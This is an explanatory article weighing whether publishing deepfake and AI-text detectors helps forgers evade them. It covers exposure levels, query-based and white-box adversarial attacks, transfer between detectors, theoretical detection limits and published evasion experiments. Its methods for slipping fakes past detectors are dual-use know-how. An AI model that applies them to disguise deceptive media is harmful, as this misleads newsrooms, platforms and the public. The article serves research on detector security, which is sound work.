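# Does Releasing Deepfake and AI-Text Detectors Help Generators Evade Them?

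## What detectors do and what releasing one means

An AI-content detector is a program that scores how likely it is that AI made an image, video, recording or text. It works from traces in the media itself, whereas a watermark detector looks for a hidden signal that the generator added on purpose. Journalists and fact-checkers run detectors on footage before they publish it, and platforms run them on uploads. Human rights groups often want one to show that a recording of an abuse is genuine when someone dismisses it as a fake. In *TRIED*, a benchmark from the human rights organisation WITNESS, anlen and Wojciak call detection tools "an invaluable resource" for people in this kind of work, but add that the tools still underperform in real use.

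Whoever builds a detector must decide who else may have it, because a propagandist can use it to check whether a fake will pass, just as a newsroom can use it to catch one. The publisher cannot tell these users apart, since a download or a request to score a video looks the same whoever sends it. *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma* (Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya, 2021) notes that an adversary "can hide inside a large user population". Vetting users narrows the group, but *Governing Access to Synthetic Media Detection Technology* (Stray, Ovadya and colleagues, 2021) warns that outsiders can still copy a trusted organisation's software or hack its accounts. Some of the people who defeat detectors are academics and hobbyists who publish their methods because they think secrecy makes for bad security, and less principled people then use those methods.

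### How a detector reaches a verdict

Most detectors are neural networks that learn from labelled examples. The builder collects genuine and AI-made items, labels them, and feeds them to the network, which gives each a score between 0 and 1. Training then adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, so that fakes score closer to 1 and genuine items closer to 0. The operator picks a threshold to turn the score into a verdict. In *RAID*, a benchmark for image detectors, Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) write the rule as f(x) ≥ τ, meaning that an image x counts as AI-made if its score f(x) reaches the threshold τ. Anyone who has the weights can compute how the score responds to each small change in x, so publishing them matters much more than publishing a description of the detector.

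The traces differ by medium. Image generators enlarge a coarse internal picture step by step, and this up-sampling leaves regular patterns among neighbouring pixels. According to *EviDet* (2026), these patterns are general enough that a detector trained on a single older generator can recognise the output of others. Other detectors pass the image through a generator and measure how closely the result matches the original, since generated images tend to reconstruct differently from photographs. Video detectors can also look for implausible motion between frames and mismatches between picture and speech, and audio detectors can look for missing pauses and breath sounds. Text detectors often use perplexity, which *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) explains as a measure of how improbable a sequence of words is according to a language model. Machine-written text tends to have lower perplexity.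 Some text detectors need no labelled examples, because an existing language model already supplies this measurement.

None of these traces is the same thing as AI authorship. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) tested detectors on photographs in which AI had filled in only one region. It found that they responded to marks that processing had left across the whole picture and could not locate the generated part. Schnell describes a similar problem with text, found in a 2023 experiment by Weixin Liang and colleagues. They ran seven detectors on 91 human-written English essays by non-native speakers, and the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% on average. When ChatGPT enriched the essays' vocabulary, the figure fell to 11.6%, so AI involvement had made the essays look more human. Those detectors are old, but it remains true that changing the trace a detector relies on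 changes its result, whether or not it changes who made the work.

Detectors can also lose much of their accuracy when nobody is trying to fool them, because they meet media unlike their training data, a problem called distribution shift. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, report an image detector that scored 98.2% accuracy on one benchmark and 76.7% on another. Established methods based on frequency patterns or reconstruction correctly identified only 0.1% to 46.3% of fakes once the images had gone through a fresh digital capture. In text, Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, found that the two best of five detectors caught 91% to 94% of what a language model wrote directly, but only 15% to 31% of human writing that a model had reworded. So when a published detector starts to miss fakes, the raw failure rate can't show whether evaders have studied the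 detector or the generators have changed for other reasons.

### Measuring the errors

Researchers commonly summarise a detector with the AUROC, the chance that it scores a random fake above a random genuine item. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC is convenient for comparing detectors because it doesn't require a threshold for calling an item fake, but it is a poor guide to how a detector performs in practice. Another measure, the true positive rate at 1% false positives, is the share of fakes a detector catches when its threshold is set to wrongly flag 1% of genuine items. *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a detector with an AUROC of 0.89 that caught fewer than 20% of AI texts at that threshold. This rate also depends on which genuine items are used to set the threshold. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated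 web content* (2026), a threshold that gave 1% false positives on benchmark text gave more on real web pages, apparently because page templates triggered the detector.

The natural measure of evasion is the attack success rate, the share of correctly flagged fakes that pass as real after the attack. If a detector flags 900 of 1,000 fakes, and 450 of those 900 pass once someone has altered them, the rate is 50%. Some papers define the rate differently. Eddoubi and colleagues use it for the relative fall in AUROC, so a drop from 0.90 to 0.45 also counts as 50%, but a platform cannot work out from that figure how many fakes would get past its own threshold. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) uses it for the share of all attacked samples that the detector gets wrong.

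One per cent of false positives sounds small. On a platform where most uploads are genuine it is not, as an example from Jia and colleagues makes plain. Take a million uploads, of which 1% are synthetic, and a detector that catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 1% of genuine items. It flags 9,000 of the 10,000 fakes. It also flags 9,900 of the 990,000 genuine uploads, so fewer than half of its flags (about 48%) are right. In general, with π for the share of uploads that are synthetic, TPR for the true positive rate and FPR for the false positive rate,

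share of flags that are right = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR).

If only one upload in a thousand is synthetic, about 8% of the same detector's flags are correct, although its AUROC does not change. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) calculates that at 1% prevalence, nearly nine in ten alerts from one combination of image detectors would be false.

To avoid penalizing honest users, a platform must act only on high scores. But a higher threshold also makes evasion easier, because an evader doesn't have to lower a fake's score as much to get it through.

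### The detection dilemma

Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya, who worked out their argument in workshops with people from media, industry and civil society, state the detection dilemma in one sentence: "the more accessible detection technology becomes, the more easily it can be circumvented". This is a claim about direction. They support it by reasoning about what different attackers could do, using invented characters such as a schoolyard bully and the technical lead of a state propaganda unit, and they do not measure how large the effect is. Their more lasting contribution may be to break "release" into five exposure levels, since a detector can be more or less open to outsiders. From most exposed to least, they are:

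1. Published trained model. Anyone can download the detector with its weights and run it in private. The attacker has white-box access, meaning the full code and weights, and can work out how to hide the particular artifacts on which the detector relies. A skilled attacker can also use it to improve a generator.
2. Open queries. Anyone can submit a nearly unlimited number of items and see the verdicts. The attacker has query access: no view of the inside, but as many attempts as it takes to find a version that passes.
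3. Published but untrained model. The developers describe the detector in full and keep the weights. An attacker with engineers, data and computing power can train a copy and practise on that. Such a stand-in is a surrogate detector, and its blind spots differ somewhat from those of the original.
4. Controlled service. The owner hosts the detector, vets its users and can cap their queries, an arrangement also known as gated access. The attacker needs a stolen account or a dishonest insider, and a sudden rise in traffic may lead the owner to shut the account.
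5. Private use. One organisation keeps the detector to itself and may not disclose that it exists. The attacker gets nothing to test against. Fakes of a kind missing from the training data still get through.

The order does not fit every attacker equally well. A bully with a phone can resubmit a video but cannot train a network from a research paper, so open queries give him more help than an untrained model does. The reverse could be true for a state laboratory, at least if the detector's owner monitors the queries.

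Using a detector also exposes it, even if the company never publishes its code. A platform that immediately labels synthetic uploads tells every uploader what its detector decided. Leibowicz and colleagues class this as open query access, the second-highest level of exposure. The platform reveals less if it waits before acting, or if it responds to an account without identifying the item that triggered the response.

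### Three routes from release to evasion

The most direct way to exploit a released detector is to alter a finished fake so that the detector misses it. With the detector's weights, an attacker can search for a small change to the image that pushes its score below the threshold while leaving the picture looking much the same. Changes worked out on one detector often fool another, an effect known as transfer, so an attacker can use a published detector as a surrogate for a private one. To measure transfer, experimenters test the altered fakes on a held-out detector, which is one that played no part in the attack. The strength of transfer matters because without it, publishing a detector would endanger only that detector and its users.

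Testing variants by query requires less of the attacker, who submits slightly different versions of the same fake and keeps whichever one passes. Leibowicz and colleagues calculate that an attacker would need 1,000 tries, on average, to get past a detector with 99.9% accuracy. This assumes that each version has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of passing, which may not be true for versions of a single video, because a detector that flags one may well flag them all. The attacker may need far fewer tries if the service returns a numerical score instead of only a yes or no, because the score shows which changes are helping.

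The remaining route is to train a generator against the detector's score, so that its output passes from the start. One standard way of building an image generator already trains it against a second network that tries to tell its pictures from real ones, and each improves as the other does. For text, the US standards institute NIST noted in a 2024 report that anyone with a language model's weights can fine-tune the model using a detector as the training signal. Unlike altering a single fake, retraining a generator helps everyone who uses it, including people who have never heard of the detector. A poster by Leibowicz and colleagues illustrates this with a story. A researcher publishes a detector, and a social network adopts it and catches a bully's deepfake. A hobbyist then uses the same published model to improve some free art software, and the bully's next deepfake, made with that software,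 gets through.

### The marginal question

All three routes exist, but that does not settle whether release does harm. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, give a framework for deciding when publishing AI research helps attackers more than defenders. Its central idea is to compare the effects of publishing with what would have happened otherwise. For detectors, this means asking how much more evasion occurs after release than would have occurred without it, and weighing that increase against how much release helps defenders.

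Some invented figures show how far this can differ from a plain count of failures. Suppose 1,000 fakes circulate, and a platform with a private detector catches 600. The platform publishes the detector, some forgers practise on it, and the platform now catches 500. It misses half of all fakes, but release accounts for only 100 of the 500 misses. Suppose also that newsrooms, which had no detector before, use the published one to catch 150 of the fakes that the platform missed. The total caught has risen from 600 to 650, even though evasion has become more common. With 50 caught by newsrooms instead of 150, release would have done net harm. (A fuller account would weigh the fakes by the damage they do, and would count the genuine recordings that a detector helps to defend.)

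The main unknown about attackers is whether they would have had the knowledge anyway, which Shevlane and Dafoe call counterfactual possession. A laboratory that can build a generator can usually train a detector to practise on, so one more published model may change little for it. People with no technical skill also gain little directly, because they cannot use the weights. Shevlane and Dafoe expect the largest effect in a "Goldilocks zone" between the two, among people who can apply a published tool but not make one. With generators, however, less skilled people can also benefit, because someone in this middle group can build a tool and pass it on to them.

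The same test applies to defenders. Large platforms have their own researchers and would probably have built something comparable without the release, but newsrooms, courts and small civil society groups would not. Stray and colleagues observe that these groups cannot access the privately held tools. They should therefore get most of the defensive gain from release, provided the detector still works when they use it.

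The comparison also depends on what counts as "without release". A researcher about to publish a detector can argue that a dozen similar ones are already public, or that a rival group will publish next month, so this one adds almost nothing. Shevlane and Dafoe refuse to count other researchers' expected publications. They argue that the researcher should ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" The two approaches can give opposite answers from the same facts, because the twentieth public detector may add almost nothing to what evaders can do even if the general practice of publishing detectors adds a great deal.

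## What theory says about secret and public detectors

### Trying until something passes

Leibowicz and colleagues estimate that it takes 1,000 tries to beat a detector that is right 99.9% of the time. This follows if each variation of a fake independently has probability p = 0.001 of passing, because the expected number of tries is then 1/p. The chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is about 63% for n = 1,000. Half of forgers would succeed within 693 tries, and 95% within about 3,000. Software can easily alter and resubmit a file that often, so on these figures a secret detector that anyone may query only delays a determined forger.

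A detector that is 99.9% accurate can miss far more than 0.1% of fakes, because accuracy also counts verdicts on genuine items. If 1% of uploads are fake, a detector that misses one fake in ten and never flags a genuine item is still 99.9% accurate. A forger would need ten tries on average to get past it.

Independence is the less plausible assumption, because some videos will be harder to disguise than others. If half of all fakes pass with probability 0.0019 per variation and the other half with 0.0001, the average is still 0.001, but the expected number of tries, averaged over fakes, rises to about 5,260, because the harder-to-disguise half need an average of 10,000 each. In the extreme case, one fake in a thousand passes in every variation and the rest pass in none. Submitting more variations of a rejected video then achieves nothing, and the forger has to make a different one.

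More detailed feedback makes a detector easier to evade. A lock with ten two-way switches has 1,024 settings, and someone who learns only whether it opened will try about half of them on average. If the lock also shows how many switches are right, flipping them one at a time takes about ten tries. A detector's numerical score gives a similar but noisier hint. A forger with the detector's weights has the best hints and can use them in private, without an account that the owner could close. Publishing the weights therefore saves forgers time and reduces their risk if anyone can already query the detector, and gives them feedback they couldn't get before if outsiders had no access.

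### The detector inside the generator

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced the method of training a generator against a second network in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. The generator turns random numbers into pictures. The second network, called the discriminator, estimates the probability that each picture it sees is real. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the pair to counterfeiters and police. Both networks play for the quantity

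V = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))],

where E is an average, x a real picture, z the random input, G(z) the picture made from it, and D the discriminator's output. In alternating steps, the discriminator's weights change to raise V and the generator's weights change to lower it. Against a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator outputs p_real(x) / (p_real(x) + p_gen(x)), so a picture that is three times as likely to come from the real collection as from the generator gets 0.75. In theory the contest ends when the two distributions coincide and the discriminator outputs 1/2 for everything. Fedus, Rosca and colleagues (2017), in *Many Paths to Equilibrium*, call the discriminator "a teacher providing training signal".

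In theory, a published detector may have limits as a tool for training generators, and a generator that beats it has not necessarily learned to make realistic media. In adversarial training the discriminator is updated along with the generator, whereas a published detector stays fixed. Goodfellow and colleagues warn that if the generator trains for too long without an update to the discriminator, it may start to produce the same output from many different inputs. A generator trained against a fixed detector could likewise end up producing only a narrow range of outputs that pass. That may be enough for a forger who needs only one clip, but it also gives the defender a recognisable pattern to train a detector on.

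A generator that fools one detector may not fool others. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) prove in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* that a generator can reduce its discriminator to guessing while its output remains far from the real distribution. A network of limited size can check only a limited range of features, and a generator can match real pictures on all of those while differing in other ways. A held-out detector may still catch the fakes if it checks other features, but it may fail if it relies on the same ones. The proof gives no estimate of how often such failures happen.

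Anyone who trains a generator in this way already has a discriminator, which limits what a published detector can add. Leibowicz and colleagues remark that thousands of engineers are "implicitly engaged in defeating detection" for this reason. But an outside detector that works on the generator's pictures detects something the discriminator missed, and publishing the detector could pass that information on to people training generators. It would add even more new information for diffusion models, which learn to make pictures by removing noise and do not need a discriminator.

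### Hiding a rule from people who adapt to it

Lenders and universities also have to decide whether to reveal how they judge people. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models the problem as a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury publishes a rule f that accepts or rejects. The Contestant has features x and can change them to y at a cost c(x, y). Acceptance is worth 1 and rejection −1, so changing features to gain acceptance is worthwhile only if it costs less than 2. The Jury wants its verdict on the altered features to match the correct verdict on the original ones. In the paper's example, the number of books at home predicts success at school, but it stops doing so once parents learn that an admissions office counts them and fill the attic with unread books.

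The Jury defends itself by anticipating this. If parents can afford to add 100 books, the Jury sets the bar 100 books higher. For costs with a simple enough structure, as in this example, Hardt and colleagues give an efficient algorithm whose accuracy comes arbitrarily close to the best achievable under a public rule. For costs in general, they show that even approximating the best rule is NP-hard, so an efficient method is unlikely to exist. On review spam from a Brazilian social network, their approach beat a standard classifier even when spammers gamed the system only a little and the estimates of the spammers' costs were rough.

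A public rule can work in such cases because some changes defeat the cheat's own purpose. A spammer who removes the link to malware no longer has a reason to send the message. Detectors usually lack this advantage because many of the traces they rely on are invisible to viewers, so a forger gives up nothing by removing them. A stricter test also does the defender more harm, since genuine photographers don't edit their pictures to pass it and the detector will wrongly flag more of them.

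Hardt and colleagues write that secrecy is "not a robust solution", because rules leak and outsiders can infer them from the decisions they produce. They concede that good accuracy may require secrecy in some cases.

Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, examine what happens when a firm hides its rule and applicants try to work it out. Each applicant sees some past decisions, perhaps those on friends' loans, forms an estimate f̂ of the rule, and adapts to the estimate. The "price of opacity" is

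err(f, f̂) − err(f, f),

which is the firm's error when applicants respond to their estimate, minus its error when they respond to the rule itself. If the price is positive, secrecy has made the firm's decisions worse.

Ghalme and colleagues prove that secrecy increases the error rate whenever it changes the outcome for a share of applicants larger than twice the error rate under transparency. Secrecy can correct a decision only where the transparent rule would have been wrong, and every other changed outcome is a new mistake. If the transparent rule errs on 5% of applicants and secrecy changes the outcome for 12%, at most 5% of applicants have a mistake corrected and at least 7% receive a new one, so the error rate rises by at least 2 percentage points.

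Keeping a classifier secret can make it much less accurate. On about 20,000 loan applications from the lending site Prosper, secrecy raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points when applicants had seen few decisions, and still by about 4 points when they had seen 4,096. In an artificial population, the increase levelled off at around 30 points even though applicants' estimates of the classifier were nearly right. Applicants who adapt do no more than they think necessary, so they end up close to the cutoff, where a small misjudgment is enough to get them rejected.

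These results don't carry over directly to detectors, because they depend on who adapts. Ghalme and colleagues also prove that secrecy changes outcomes only by rejecting people who would have been accepted under transparency. In lending, many of these people are creditworthy applicants who guessed the rule wrongly. With a detector, acceptance means passing as real, and most of those who adapt are forgers. If honest photographers leave their pictures alone, every changed outcome is a fake that would have passed under transparency but fails under secrecy. For any given detector, the price of opacity is then zero or negative, meaning that secrecy either leaves error unchanged or reduces it. Text is a partial exception, because a student who fears a false accusation may reword her own essay and, without a detector to check it, make it more likely to be flagged.

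*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) shows that secrecy can backfire even if only cheats adapt. In its model, a defender updates a rule after each case and hides the current version, while people respond to a weighted average of past versions. In the usual model with a public rule, someone who cannot pass leaves their features unchanged, so the defender sees their true features. With a hidden rule, people may alter their features even when doing so won't help them pass, and the defender has to learn from misleading data. In the worst case, this multiplies the defender's mistakes by 1/(1 − γ), where γ measures how long people remember old rules, or by the number of different sets of original features that people can make look the same. With γ = 0.9, the first factor is 10.

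The result gives some reason to doubt that secrecy always helps over time, but it relies on strong assumptions. One is that a perfect rule exists. Another is that the defender learns the truth after every decision, whereas a platform often never finds out whether an upload was fake. A third is that old rules become known, and the closest real arrangement would be a platform that publishes each detector when retiring it.

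### How much there is to protect

Keeping a detector secret helps only if fakes differ enough from real media for a detector to catch them. Total variation distance (TV) measures that difference. For text, TV is the largest gap, across all possible sets of passages, between the probability that an AI text falls in the set and the probability that a human text does. It is 0 if AI and human texts have identical distributions and 1 if the distributions do not overlap.

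A detector in effect picks out one such set and flags everything in it. Its true positive rate therefore cannot exceed its false positive rate by more than TV:

TPR ≤ FPR + TV.

Averaging this ceiling over all false positive rates, with TPR capped at 1, gives the limit that Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) derive in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

If TV is 0.2, the best possible AUROC is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. At a 1% false-positive rate, the best detector catches at most 21% of AI texts. Catching 90% at that rate requires a TV of at least 0.89. Schnell expresses the same limit as an error rate. On an even mix of human and AI texts, any detector is wrong at least (1 − TV)/2 of the time, which is 40% when TV is 0.2. These limits apply equally to secret and public detectors.

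The mathematics is sound, but people often conclude from it that detection is bound to fail, which follows only if TV also shrinks as generators improve. Sadasivan and colleagues support this assumption with two experiments. In one, they trained small networks on artificial sequences short enough to calculate TV exactly. In the other, they compared four sizes of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, after sorting its vocabulary into five groups to make the estimate manageable. TV fell as the models grew in both experiments, but this is thin evidence about current systems. *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?* (2025) observes that AI output could come arbitrarily close to natural content, but the theorem doesn't force it to. A developer who trains a model to give useful answers, whether or not they sound human, may leave a gap between the two. Watermarks widen that gap on purpose,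 so the limit is much less severe for watermarked output.

Aczel, Vettor and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection* that once generated images follow the same distribution as real ones, no detector can do better than always guessing whichever kind is more common. Their experiments suggest that generators come closer to matching some kinds of images than others. They trained generators and detectors on 19 collections of small images, and fakes were easiest to detect in collections of medium complexity. The generators copied simple images almost perfectly, while in very varied collections their mistakes were hard to tell from the normal variation among images. In one medical collection, raising the resolution from 32 to 128 pixels a side brought all the detectors to very high accuracy. The larger images gave the generator more opportunities to make mistakes.

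In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) reply to Sadasivan and colleagues that a defender often has more than one text to judge. If a phrase appeared in 45% of a human's posts and 55% of a bot's, and the posts differed in no other way, TV would be 0.1, and even the best detector would misjudge a single post 45% of the time. Over 100 posts from one account, the phrase would appear in an average of 45 posts for a human and 55 for a bot, with a standard deviation of about 5, so a cut-off at 50 would misjudge about 16% of accounts. Over 400 posts, the error would fall to about 2%. Chakraborty and colleagues show that the number of samples needed for a given AUROC grows with 1/TV², so halving TV quadruples the number of posts needed.

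Schnell notes that the two results are compatible, since one describes what happens as the distributions converge and the other describes what more evidence can reveal while they still differ. The reply helps a platform looking for automated accounts, because such accounts post a lot, but not a newsroom that has one leaked recording and no way to get 399 more. The simple version of the calculation assumes that one source wrote every post independently, so an operator who mixes in human writing would weaken it. A longer text also gives more evidence, but Schnell points out that length alone does not guarantee that the error will shrink to zero.

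These bounds limit how much detection secrecy can protect. At 1% false positives and a TV of 0.2, a private detector catches at most 21% of fakes, so the platform would lose at most 21 percentage points of detection even if publication let every forger escape. At a TV of 0.05, it would lose at most 6. Publication would have less potential benefit too, because newsrooms would receive an equally weak tool. Secrecy should therefore matter most for fakes that are still easy to tell from real media, and for detection over whole accounts, where small differences add up. Publication could also reduce TV if developers use the detector to remove telltale traces from their generators' output.

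### When disclosure helps security

Cryptographers have long distrusted secret designs. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. This is possible because a key is random, easy to replace, and not revealed by knowing how the cipher works. The closest thing a detector has to a key is its weights, but new weights trained on similar data may well have similar blind spots, so a forger who has studied the old ones keeps much of the advantage. Kerckhoffs's principle is therefore a reason to build detectors that still work once published, but it doesn't show that a detector that depends on obscurity will. Leibowicz and colleagues point out that fraud prevention often relies on a period of obscurity.

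Whether disclosure helps depends on the field. Shevlane and Dafoe cite a 2004 paper by the legal scholar Peter Swire, who contrasts open-source software with military defences. Software flaws are hard to keep secret, and disclosing them prompts programmers to fix them, whereas an army that publishes a map of its minefields learns little from outsiders. The flaws in a detector open to unlimited queries are also hard to keep secret, because forgers can probe it until they find them. A detector that an organisation uses privately and rarely is more like the minefield.

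Shevlane and Dafoe argue that the effect of publishing a flaw depends heavily on whether defenders can then fix it. A software company can often fix a flaw completely within weeks and send the patch to users automatically. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to give up master-key locks. Detectors fall between these two cases. A platform can retrain a detector and replace it on its own servers, but copies that newsrooms have downloaded may stay out of date.

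Retraining can also be only a partial fix. Shevlane and Dafoe describe an experiment with Grover, a model that a University of Washington team built to write and detect fake news. The team ran Grover's articles through the detector and kept those that passed. These articles were harder to detect unless the detector first trained on many of them. Shevlane and Dafoe count this as a reason against making detectors freely available, but the experiment also shows that a defender can recover if someone collects enough of the new fakes. The recovery lasts until forgers change their method again, and retraining won't help if a fake leaves no usable trace.

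Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Their main reason is that AI misuse often exploits social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice, which are on average harder to change than software. This is a stronger argument against publishing a voice generator than against publishing a detector, because a detector can at least be retrained. They also argue, more relevantly for detectors, that attackers can sometimes use knowledge of a defense, such as the design of a detection system, to evade it.

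Whether attackers would have had the knowledge anyway, a question called counterfactual possession, depends on what a detector's publisher releases. The general idea that generators leave patterns among neighbouring pixels is already public, so repeating it gives forgers almost nothing. The weights of a particular detector reveal much more, but a forger who can train a surrogate detector may not need them. Publishing the weights helps that forger much only if the surrogate's blind spots don't closely match those of the private detector.

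## Experiments that vary how much the attacker knows

Researchers can measure how much a forger gains from having a detector's weights rather than only a surrogate. They take fakes that the detector catches, alter them using a given level of access to it, and count how many then pass.

### The first comparisons

Carlini and Farid (2020), in *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks*, compared full access with none on a single image detector. The detector had an AUROC of about 0.96, which compressing or blurring the images barely lowered. When they used its weights to change pixels by the smallest step that an image file can record, the AUROC fell to 0.0005. The detector then rated almost every fake as more genuine than almost every photograph, which is far worse than guessing. Half of the fakes passed as genuine after changes to only 1% of their pixels.

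For the attack without access, the researchers trained their own detector and used it to work out alterations to the fakes. Their detector made about three times as many errors as the target, yet the alterations still lowered the target's AUROC to 0.22. Both results are disastrous for the defender, but the AUROC of 0.0005 from the attack with access is worse. At a 1% false positive rate, a detector with an AUROC of 0.22 could catch at most about 22% of the altered fakes, while one with an AUROC of 0.0005 could catch at most about 0.05%.

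"No access" is a generous label here. The home-made detector used a smaller version of the target's network design and learned from the same generator's pictures. Carlini and Farid assumed on purpose that a forger knows what general kind of detector is in place, since they think a defence is only interesting if it survives that knowledge. (They kept their own code private all the same, to make the attacks harder to reuse, "however marginally".)

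Query access falls between these two extremes. In *Adversarial Deepfakes*, Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2020) used 280 face-swapped or otherwise manipulated videos to attack two detectors that judge one frame at a time. With full access and alterations designed to survive video compression, over 98% of frames passed as real on either detector, even after compression. With query access, the attacker could not see the weights and could judge each change only by the probability that the detector assigned to the altered frame. On compressed video, 84% of frames then passed one detector and 78% passed the other.

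The 78% success rate given in UC San Diego's news release about the work, *Deepfake Detectors can be Defeated, Computer Scientists Show for the First Time*, is for an attacker who saw a numerical score for every attempt and knew how the detector finds and crops faces, not for one who knew nothing. The attack also needed an average of 2,153 queries per frame. At 30 frames a second, a ten-second clip would take about 650,000 queries, which any owner who watches the traffic should notice. The alterations were two to four times as large as those made with full access. The 78% also includes some frames that the detector would have missed anyway, since it misjudged between 10% and 23% of test items before any attack, depending on how the fakes were made.

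A third detector, which examines seven frames together, was harder to evade using queries. Every compressed sequence evaded it when the attacker had the weights, but 51% did when the attacker had only the scores.

Neekhara, Dolhansky and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Threats to DeepFake Detection*, point out that a detector's owner can block this kind of attack by capping queries and withholding the score. Neither measure stops a forger who practises on somebody else's detector. The researchers tested this approach on the winning entries of the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a public contest whose winners had released their designs. Alterations designed in the ordinary way to fool one entry worked poorly against the others, because the entries differ in how they locate, crop and resize faces. Alterations designed to tolerate those differences worked markedly better. Small differences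 in processing therefore give a private detector some protection, but a determined attacker can remove much of it.

They also produced single patterns that work when added to every frame of almost any video. Altering a video frame by frame takes expertise, but anyone can apply a ready-made pattern, so a released detector can help unskilled forgers here too.

### Transfer among seven image detectors

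Eddoubi and colleagues attacked seven image detectors, and because they tried every detector as a surrogate for every other, their results show when transfer works. With full access, the AUROC dropped to 0.00 for five of the detectors and to 0.03 and 0.05 for the other two. (These figures, like those below unless noted, are for the middle of three strengths of alteration.)

With a single surrogate, the outcome depended mostly on network design. Three of the seven detectors analyze images with CLIP, a large model trained on pictures paired with captions. Alterations designed to fool one CLIP-based detector cut the AUROC of the other two by 78% to 95%, but cut the AUROC of two detectors with an older design, ResNet-50, by less than 6%. Attacks on either ResNet-50 detector cut the other's AUROC by more than 93% but had little effect on two of the three CLIP-based detectors. Whichever detector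 served as the surrogate, the AUROC of at least one target stayed almost the same.

Shared training data does not seem to explain the pattern. Eddoubi and colleagues retrained both ResNet-50 detectors and one of the CLIP-based detectors on the same images, and attacks still barely transferred from one design to the other. A company that keeps its detector's weights secret but announces that the detector uses CLIP may therefore be revealing much of what a forger needs.

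An attacker who doesn't know a detector's design can train the attack on several surrogates at once. Eddoubi and colleagues optimised image alterations against six detectors together and tested them on a seventh, holding out each detector in turn. The held-out detector's AUROC fell by 55% to 98%, depending on the detector. The average fall was about 82%, compared with 99% when the attacker had the target's own weights. So for a detector that resembles others already in public, publishing the weights added about 17 percentage points to the fall. It added almost nothing for two of the CLIP-based detectors and about 45 points for the most resistant detector, which judges an image in tiny patches.

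Those 17 points are the marginal effect of publishing one more detector when six are already available. They are weak evidence of the effect of publishing detectors in general, because the 82% also depended on having six published detectors to practise on. Shevlane and Dafoe raised this difficulty with judging each release separately.

The held-out detectors were also easy targets, since most of them were closely related to one of the six surrogates. Eddoubi and colleagues tested images altered to fool all seven detectors on nine others not used in the attack. The AUROC fell by 63% and 81% for two of the nine, but by only 13% to 28% for the rest. Random noise of the same maximum size had reduced the AUROC of the seven detectors used in the attack by 10% to 16% on average, so for some of the nine the alterations may have done little more than noise would. The comparison is rough because they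 did not report the effect of noise on the nine.

Other features of the experiment make the attack look stronger than it would be for a forger. Eddoubi and colleagues altered the genuine images as well as the fakes, raising the scores of the genuine images and lowering those of the fakes, whereas a forger controls only the fakes. The alterations are also somewhat visible at this strength, and Eddoubi and colleagues decline to call them imperceptible. Ordinary JPEG compression, which many websites apply to uploads, reduced the effect on the held-out CLIP-based detectors from 87–98% to 45–67%, although it protected the ResNet-50 detectors much less. But the attack was general-purpose, and a forger who prepared for compression might keep more of its effect.

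More recent work suggests that an unusual detector can withstand attacks transferred from other detectors fairly well. In *Ghosts Beneath Textures*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026) built one that examines how fine textures in different parts of an image relate to each other. It still caught 88% of fakes that they had altered using other detectors as surrogates, and 82% when the alterations were strongest. They did not test attacks that used its weights or were tailored to it in any other way. If it is as fragile as the others when attackers have its weights, publishing them would help attackers far more than publishing those of another CLIP-based detector. On present evidence, secrecy is most useful for detectors that differ from everything already public.

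### Detectors that share a published method

The weights may hardly matter for reconstruction-based detectors, which judge an image by how closely a generator can reproduce it. The simplest versions need no training. They use the generator's autoencoder, which compresses an image and then reconstructs it, and they flag any image that it reproduces too well.

Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026), in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, explain why this gives the attacker something close to white-box access. The autoencoder replaces the trained network used in other detectors, and anyone who made a picture with an openly available generator already has it. The attacker only has to alter the picture so that the autoencoder reproduces it badly, and doesn't need the detector's code or even its name to do so.

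The experiment used 300 generated images and 100 photographs, and altered only the generated ones. All three detectors received the same altered images, and slight alterations lowered their AUROC to 0.5 or less. The attack also worked when the attacker used a different autoencoder from the defender's. An operator can keep a detector's autoencoders and threshold secret, but neither secret gave much protection.

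A description of a detector usually reveals much less than its weights, but for these detectors it reveals nearly everything. Publishing the principle and releasing the generators exposed them, so a newsroom that now shares its own version of the code adds almost no danger. A future detector that relies on the same principle would probably be weak from its first day, even if its owner kept its existence secret.

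The result applies to generators whose autoencoders are public, and an attack on images from a closed commercial generator may work less well. It may not apply to detectors that learn from labelled examples. The fullest version of one detector recovered some of its accuracy by adding a second measurement, which became more reliable as the alterations grew stronger. This suggests that combining signals an attacker cannot easily suppress together could help defend against such attacks, though the test covered only 100 images from one generator.

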